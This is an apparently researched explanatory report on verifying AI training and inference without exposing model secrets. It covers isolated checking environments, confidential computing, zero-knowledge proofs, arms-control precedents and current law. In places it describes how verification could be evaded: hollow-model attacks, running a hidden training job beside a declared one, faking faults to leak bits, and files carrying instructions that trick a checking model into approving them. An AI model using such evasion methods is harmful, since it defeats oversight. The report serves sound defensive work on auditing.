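A developer who knew about the method could defeat it by generating the starting weights on an ordinary processor, or by overwriting the unused rows before release. A US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips from its next model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* (February 2026). DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek removed one.

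Fainter traces may be harder to remove. Tong and colleagues report in *SeedPrints* that they could still identify a model's starting seed after long training and later changes to its weights. Their method does not link a model to a type of chip.

The companies hadn't commented on DePue's study in the sources The Vanguard reviewed. When Reuters asked about the official's claims in February, Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he hasn't named those researchers. Soha also cites an analysis from 14 November, two days after publication, which found that the public code covered only five sets of weights and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

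## Checking a run without exposing its secrets

Until an audit begins, the auditor needs only hashes, which reveal nothing useful. To replay part of the run, the auditor needs the original files: the weights, the optimizer state, the training data and the code. These are what a developer most wants to protect. Random sampling doesn't protect them, because every checkpoint contains the whole model, and an auditor who replays one segment out of 10,000 still receives a complete copy.

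There are three main ways to give the auditor a result without sharing the files. A sealed group of computers can run the replay and release only a verdict. A chip with confidential computing can run it in memory that the chip's owner can't read. Or the developer can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was correct without revealing the files.

| Method | What the two sides must trust | What could leak | Cost |
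|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated checking environment | Their own computers, and the guarding of the site | A few bits through faked faults | Several replays, plus guards |
| Confidential computing | The chip's maker | Anything that a flaw in the chip exposes | Slightly more than one replay |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics, and the software that checks the proof | Often the model's architecture | Tens to thousands of times the original computation |

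### Inside the isolated checking environment

Cankaya prefers an isolated checking environment inside the developer's own data centre, so that no secrets leave the building. It contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the developer, one by the auditor and one by a third party. The clusters come from different suppliers and run different software, because a flaw common to all of them could corrupt every verdict.

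Cankaya describes the process for an inference request. For a segment of training, it would go like this:

1. The auditor sends the hashes of the chosen segment over a one-way link. The sending end has a laser and no sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor and no laser. The developer can also monitor the link for any signal going the wrong way.
2. The developer enters both checkpoints, the batches between them and the settings. Splitters give each cluster an identical copy.
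3. Each cluster checks the files against the auditor's hashes and replays the segment. It can also screen the data for forbidden content.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes out over a link that both sides can read. If they disagree, nothing leaves.

The verdict has to be very short, because any extra space in it could hide a message. If the segment passes, the environment releases only the hashes that the auditor asked about. If it fails, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious files.

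A computer simple enough for one side to trust fully is too slow to replay training. Cankaya therefore has each side use a small trusted computer to supervise ordinary AI chips that nobody needs to trust. The trusted computer gives the chips the first checkpoint and the batches, but withholds the second checkpoint so that a rigged chip can't return it without doing the work. However, the developer supplies the inputs and could try to hide a message to a rigged chip in them. The arrangement also lets every side replay on the developer's type of GPU, which avoids rounding differences between chip types.

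Cankaya thinks the whole environment might fit into three server racks. Checking a large training run would probably take more. In the earlier example, each side would need 128 chips just to hold the model. Those chips would take about 34 hours to replay one segment and 420 days to replay 300 segments. To finish in 90 days, each side would need about 600 chips. Three such clusters would equal 9 per cent of the 20,000 chips that did the training.

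The environment also needs much stricter guarding than the rest of the data centre. A slow leak from the training cluster may not matter, since a model takes up terabytes. But the auditor's computers in the environment work directly on the developer's secrets, so Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could be serious. It isn't yet clear how to supply the environment with power securely, or how to load new checking software. Sharing one environment among several data centres would leave fewer sites to guard, but the developer's files would then have to be sent to it.

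### Precedents from arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict. Measuring a warhead's radiation can help confirm that it is real, but the measurements can also reveal how it is built. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, which analyse the measurements in isolation and show the inspector only the conclusion.

Cankaya describes two warhead inspection systems, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and it shows the inspector only whether the warhead passed. TRIS analyses a compressed radiation spectrum with hardware built for one operation.

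These systems are good precedents for releasing only a verdict, but their hardware is a poor model for checking AI. Simple electronics can process a radiation spectrum, which is a short list of numbers, while a replay needs some of the most complex chips ever made. Cankaya therefore relies on comparing results from separate computers. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use such comparisons, though usually to catch breakdowns rather than sabotage.

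A closer precedent is TrustGuard, a research system in which a small device sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The device repeats the processor's arithmetic and blocks any output it can't confirm. Its prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification).

### When a mismatch could be a fault

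If a replay produces the wrong result, someone may have lied, or one of the machines may only have had a fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute on ambiguous technical evidence.

Cankaya proposes testing the system before using it, so that both sides know what its ordinary faults look like. The agreed investigation then proceeds in stages, each disclosing more than the last, until it is clear whether the cause was error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details open because they are partly political.

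The auditor can begin by repeating the replay. A mismatch caused by a passing fault in the checking equipment should disappear. One caused by false data will recur, but so will one caused by a fault in the original run, because the effects of that fault are in the developer's checkpoint. If the arithmetic is exact, Arun and colleagues' search procedure can find the first operation that differs. A single wrong bit there suggests a hardware fault, while a false batch would usually change many values at once. If a developer's records contain far more of these faults than its hardware normally produces, the auditor should look for another explanation.

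The auditor's side could also fake faults to steal information. Its cluster could give the wrong verdict whenever the answer to some question about the developer's secrets is yes. The clusters would then disagree, and the auditor could infer from the missing verdict that the answer is yes. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to set a limit on faults and investigate if there are more.

Even a low limit on failed checks lets some information through, because the auditor sees which checks failed. With 300 checks and at most three failures, there are about 4.5 million possible patterns, enough to carry 22 bits. That is a negligible part of a model, but it could encode the answers to 22 yes-or-no questions about how the developer built it.

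### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, a single cluster can do the replay. The developer and the auditor first agree on a checking program. The developer reads the chip's attestation to confirm that it loaded this program and not one that copies the weights, then encrypts the files and sends them. Inside the protected area, the program decrypts the files, checks their hashes, replays the segment and signs the verdict. The auditor learns that a genuine chip loaded the agreed program and whether the program accepted the files. Only the chips that do the checking need to support confidential computing, so the developer can train on any hardware.

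Confidential computing adds little overhead, at least for inference. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests in which it reduced an H100's throughput by 2.9 per cent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one. But a large replay has to run on many servers, and in April 2025 Nvidia's privacy mode covered only one server at a time. Developers have their own reasons to improve the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

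A domestic regulator might well accept this method, because the regulator and the developer can both trust the same chip maker. Rival states probably can't agree on a chip maker they both trust. If an American auditor checks a Chinese developer on Nvidia chips, the developer has to put its weights into an American product, whose maker could be forced to help the US government read them. If they use Chinese chips instead, the auditor has to worry about forged verdicts. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

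### What a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the earlier one-weight model, the auditor might hold hashes of the starting weight, the training example and the final weight. The developer proves that it knows three values that produce these hashes, and that one training step on this example turns the starting weight into the final one. The auditor can confirm this without learning that the weight went from 2 to 2.6 or that the example was x = 1 and y = 5.

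To make such a proof, the developer writes the computation as a long list of equations. The developer commits to a value for every quantity in them, including intermediate results, and then shows that these values satisfy the equations.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main techniques. Matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can prove a sum of a million terms in 20 short rounds. In each round the developer sends a simple formula, and the auditor tests it at a random point. This works because two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once. The auditor chooses from up to 2^256 points, so a false formula has almost no chance of passing. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to write as equations, so the developer proves that each input-output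 pair it used appears in a table of correct pairs.

A proof is usually quick to check but slow to make. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues put the total memory needed to prove one LoRA fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model at about 2.9 TB. The work fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

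### What proofs of inference cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds on a single A100. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary 24-thread processor can check it in 17 seconds.

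At that rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about 9 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still needs roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software does to process the same text.

FlashProve's proofs cover an integer version of the model, while ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest company that runs its model in the usual way would therefore fail an exact check. Infobae lists other limits, including that the model's architecture has to be public and that the time a proof takes might leak information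 about the weights.

Song tries to avoid the integer version by checking a random sample of the original floating-point operations, each with a small allowance for rounding. In tests on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, making a proof took about 100 times as long as generating the reply. Under the default settings, a company could get almost half of the computation wrong without being caught, and stricter settings require more computation. Song is an independent researcher, and these are the only results so far.

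Even slow proofs are useful if an auditor checks only a random sample of requests. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs serving a 13-billion-parameter model, with another 100 making proofs at zkLLM's speed. In a day, those 100 could produce proofs for about 11,000 randomly chosen requests. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of all requests broke the rules.

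### What proofs of training cost

Proofs of training are much less advanced. The table gives the largest results that Xia and colleagues list for three kinds of proof.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds on one GPU |
| zkLLMPoT | That a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds on one GPU, for the operations it covers |
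| VeriDP | That training limited each example's influence and added noise, to protect privacy | 11.2 million parameters | Up to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core |

The largest training computation in the table is therefore a single LoRA step, which leaves the model's 13 billion original weights unchanged. Making the proof took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves with 2,048-token inputs, the proof took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has. zkLLMPoT tests only the resulting checkpoint, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it can't show how the developer produced that checkpoint.

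If proofs of full training also took 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving the 300 segments from the earlier audit would take 30 times as much computation as the whole run. A developer willing to add 1 per cent to the run's computation could prove only 26 of its 2.6 million steps. That would give the auditor a 94 per cent chance of catching a developer who misreported one step in ten, but only a 23 per cent chance if the developer misreported one in a hundred.

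In the June 2026 proposal *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that this overhead comes from the current approach and isn't inherent in zero-knowledge proofs. In their design, the developer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights before training. At every step, the chips hash some of each layer's intermediate values, and network taps hash the traffic between servers.

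When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on its own GPUs and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove it ran another program correctly. The virtual machine confirms that the values match the earlier hashes, then recomputes a random sample of them in the same 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used. For a matrix multiplication, it might multiply one row by one column and check a single entry of the result. Checking a sample makes the proof much smaller than recomputing the whole step would, but it could miss tampering if the developer changed only a few values.

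Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, but this figure is a target, and nobody has built the system.

| Part of the cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the arithmetic repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Reported for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for software not yet written; the existing version adds 1.6–3.3% |
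| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | Calculated from 81 TB of storage |
| Making the proofs | Not included | None |

The estimate also assumes that the chips don't split the arithmetic within a layer, although they commonly do in large runs. When they do, the existing settings for making results repeatable cut the speed of some exchanges between chips by 64 to 89 per cent. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, which excludes many current frontier models. The researchers list 13 open problems. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and expect special verification chips to take six to ten years.

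Other groups are working on narrower proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions research at the University of Birmingham on proving facts such as how much computation a training run used. Proving that amount would be enough to enforce a simple limit on the run's size.

### What a valid result leaves open

All of these methods can confirm that the declared computation was correct, but not that the chips did nothing else. Song acknowledges that a FlashProve-Next proof shows only that a company has a valid record of the computation, not which GPU did the work. A developer could train a permitted model on half of a cluster and a forbidden one on the other half, then give a valid proof of the permitted run. The auditor still has to match the declared run to memory snapshots or network traffic, and account for the remaining chip time.

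That accounting can go wrong if the declared run needed less work than it appears to have needed. Song describes Hollow-LLM, an attack on proofs of inference that fills a large model with weights chosen to make most of its arithmetic trivial. The proof is valid, but the computation takes far less work than the model's size suggests. A developer might try something similar in training, declaring a large hollow run to explain chip time that it used for a forbidden one.

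A valid result also doesn't show that the training data were acceptable. A hash identifies the data, but a person or program has to read them to find out whether they include, say, code for breaking into computers. Another AI model could do this in the isolated environment. Cankaya points to Agentic Witnessing, a method in which a model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". However, the files might contain instructions that trick the model into approving them.

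Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to prove that a developer applied an agreed filter to its data. A simple filter, such as a list of banned sources, might take little compute to prove. If the filter were a language model as large as the one FlashProve used, proving that it had read all 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example would take 20,000 H100s about 105 days at FlashProve's speed, longer than the training run itself. Proving that it had read a random thousandth of the text would take one H100 nearly six years, and the sample would probably miss forbidden material if there were only a small amount.

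## What has been built and how long the rest may take

No known published trial covers a complete audit, from hardware record through commitment, challenge and replay to verdict, on a frontier training run or even on a small model. Researchers have combined the later steps, but without the hardware record.

### Replays without a hardware record

*SciCheck* comes closest, since its auditor replays random segments of training that the developer has already committed to. But the models were tiny, and all the checkpoints came from the developer's own training software.

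*OVIG* works in much the same way, with one more simplification: the training task is public, so the checking committee can work out the order of the batches before training starts. A frontier developer is unlikely to publish its training task, so a realistic trial would also have to include a confidential replay. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the replay takes place in protected hardware, but the company that trains the model also computes the hashes that its customer checks.

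These arrangements suit a customer who has paid for a model and wants to know that the training happened as agreed. An auditor also wants to know what else the company's chips did that month, which none of these checks would reveal.

Xia and colleagues probably ran the largest replay experiment found so far, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but it covered only LoRA fine-tuning. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* presents Verde, a system Arun and colleagues designed for settling disputes, as a working product for outsourced training and inference. This is the company's own claim, and there is no known independent test of it on a large run.

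The recording devices are less finished than the replay software. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe covered one GPU, the FlexHEG prototype measures power but takes no memory snapshots, and the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed exists only as a slow simulation.

### Prototypes and programmes in 2026

Amodo Design may be the first to combine network taps with recomputation in a trial. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The recomputation uses DiFR, which checks a language model's answers by running the model again, so it applies to inference rather than training.

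A second company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to attack the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That should be valuable because most published accuracy figures come from the people who built the method being tested.

Inference verification has come first partly because there is a market for it. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Much of the discussion was about proving which version of a model is running. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this looks feasible with current methods, and developers want it anyway as a defence against insiders who might tamper with a model. Anthropic had already promised a prototype, and it released FlashProve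 in November.

Progress on inference doesn't carry over easily to training. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, and that this one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Training changes the weights at every step, so it can't reuse one commitment in this way. Anthropic warns that even for inference, the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code may not match. The workshop listed evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research.

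The field is small but has started to attract money. Cankaya recounts in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that an earlier workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, brought together about 40 people. By the May workshop, its organisers were offering fast research grants, the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for new organisations, and Amodo, Lucid and RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. On 28 July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the government to speed up verification research. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worth it, but they think the option is cheap enough to prepare.

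### Published estimates

Two papers assess how close these tools are to use. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by Samar Ansari, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

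| Source | What it judges | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Network taps and isolated checking, added to existing data centres | Deployment should take weeks or months (a design requirement) |
| Scher and Thiergart | One version of FlexHEG, added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proofs of training | About 36 months to a deployable proof of concept |
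| Harack and colleagues | Rules on data-centre computation | Not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Operation counters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
| Baker and colleagues | Security features in chips, network taps and power sensors | A cheat could probably get round them until research makes substantial progress |

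The different endpoints of these estimates make the gap between them look larger than it is. Scher and Thiergart's two years end with a tested design, while Ansari's estimate, which comes from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, ends when enough of the world's chips contain the counters. If chip companies had started in April 2026, when the survey appeared, they would reach that point between October 2031 and April 2034. At least half of that time is spent waiting for new chips to replace old ones, and a device that fits onto existing chips would avoid most of that wait.

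The estimates also assume different opponents. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which a cheating state can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly make small amounts of computing more dangerous, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. A domestic regulator with cooperative companies has an easier job. Ansari suggests that it could begin with the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, although these are the weakest option against a determined cheat because engineers designed them for debugging.

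How ready the technology is also depends on how much the auditor needs to know. Amodo gives three examples of claims that a developer might have to prove: that some chips do only inference, that they run a particular approved model, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The last requires close to full reconstruction. In Ansari's ratings, power monitoring is deployable now as a rough sign of large-scale computing, while exact operation counts from the chip still "require R&D", which on this scale means that nobody has a working prototype.

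None of the estimates covers the complete chain for a training run, and some of the missing pieces are research problems, which are harder to schedule than the manufacture of a network tap. Baker and colleagues list two that are especially relevant. One is to show from the traffic between a cluster's chips that the cluster ran only the declared work. The other is to detect code or data designed to fool a partial replay.

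### Months, new hardware, or something else for now

Cankaya argues for using parts that anyone can already buy. New AI chips take years to arrive, and nobody knows how to show that an advanced chip is free of sabotage, so a system that must be ready quickly can't depend on them. Cankaya also wants the additions to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 per cent. But these are requirements in a working draft on which Cankaya is seeking expert criticism. No known commercial tap hashes traffic at full speed, and the supply of optical switches falls far short of what worldwide sampling would need. A demonstration on a data centre's external traffic within months seems plausible, but covering the internal traffic of every large training cluster in that time seems much less so.

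Baker and colleagues think taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but that the strongest taps need redesigned hardware around the chip. Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they would require replacing chips that aren't secure enough. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that needs both purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have verified. Waiting for better hardware is also risky. Ansari argues that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this period may last about as long as the features take to develop.

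Some people who work on verification would start with inference and leave training until later, relying on audits of finished models in the meantime. The great advantage is that outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo already test models for developers. Testing a model is also a more direct way to check a rule about what it can do than reconstructing its training. But the evaluators often have few resources and little view of how developers build their models, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation to be at an early stage. Testing a finished model also can't show how much computing went into it or what else the developer trained, so these audits can't replace reconstruction if the rule limits training itself.

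A government that wants to limit training soon could try to prevent it instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart favour the kind of limit on data exchange that Amodo has prototyped, applied for instance to groups of 128 chips. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips. A cruder option is to switch the data centres off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require this, along with inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the data centres to restart. David says he isn't an expert, but his point is useful because the tools may matter most for reducing what governments would have to give up to sign an agreement.

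Finished tools wouldn't guarantee an agreement. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but inspections created opportunities to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. The number of replays in an AI agreement would be a similar political choice, because each extra replay would give the auditor more certainty but also increase the risk of exposing the developer's secrets.

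### What the law requires

No known law or agreement requires developers to make or keep hardware-level records of training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The training run in the earlier example, on 20,000 chips for 90 days, used about six times that amount, but the authorities would depend on the developer to report it. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the EU, the UK and the former US rules all rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the same of compute thresholds in general, and attribute this to the lack of any technical method for verifying training.

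The US executive order that ended in January 2025 covered some hardware as well as large training runs. It applied to cloud companies' clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough networking. The 20,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19 operations a second, so neither this rule nor the threshold of 10^26 operations for a single training run would have covered them. The order required companies to report qualifying clusters but not to log what those clusters computed.

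Newer American proposals also concentrate on reports that developers write, rather than records that their chips produce. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require developers to publish how they manage risk, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the dangers of using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would extend incident reporting to models that a company uses only internally.

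Several leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, thezvi summarises it as voluntary commitments, internal controls, and layers of internal and external review. An outside reviewer might ask for hardware records, but the summary includes no requirement for companies to have any. International proposals are still concepts or in early negotiation, according to Ansari, and depend on mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form governments could use.

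Ansari's survey is a secondary source and covers only three jurisdictions, so it can't rule out a narrower duty somewhere, for example in the conditions of an export licence. Settling that would require reading the statutes and licences.

For now, the most useful records may be the ones cloud companies keep to bill their customers. These include the type of chip, the hours used, the network layout and the power drawn. Ansari rates them as ready for use in monitoring today. They could help an auditor check the size of a declared run, but each company sees only its own part of a run split among several, and the records don't cover developers that train on their own chips.
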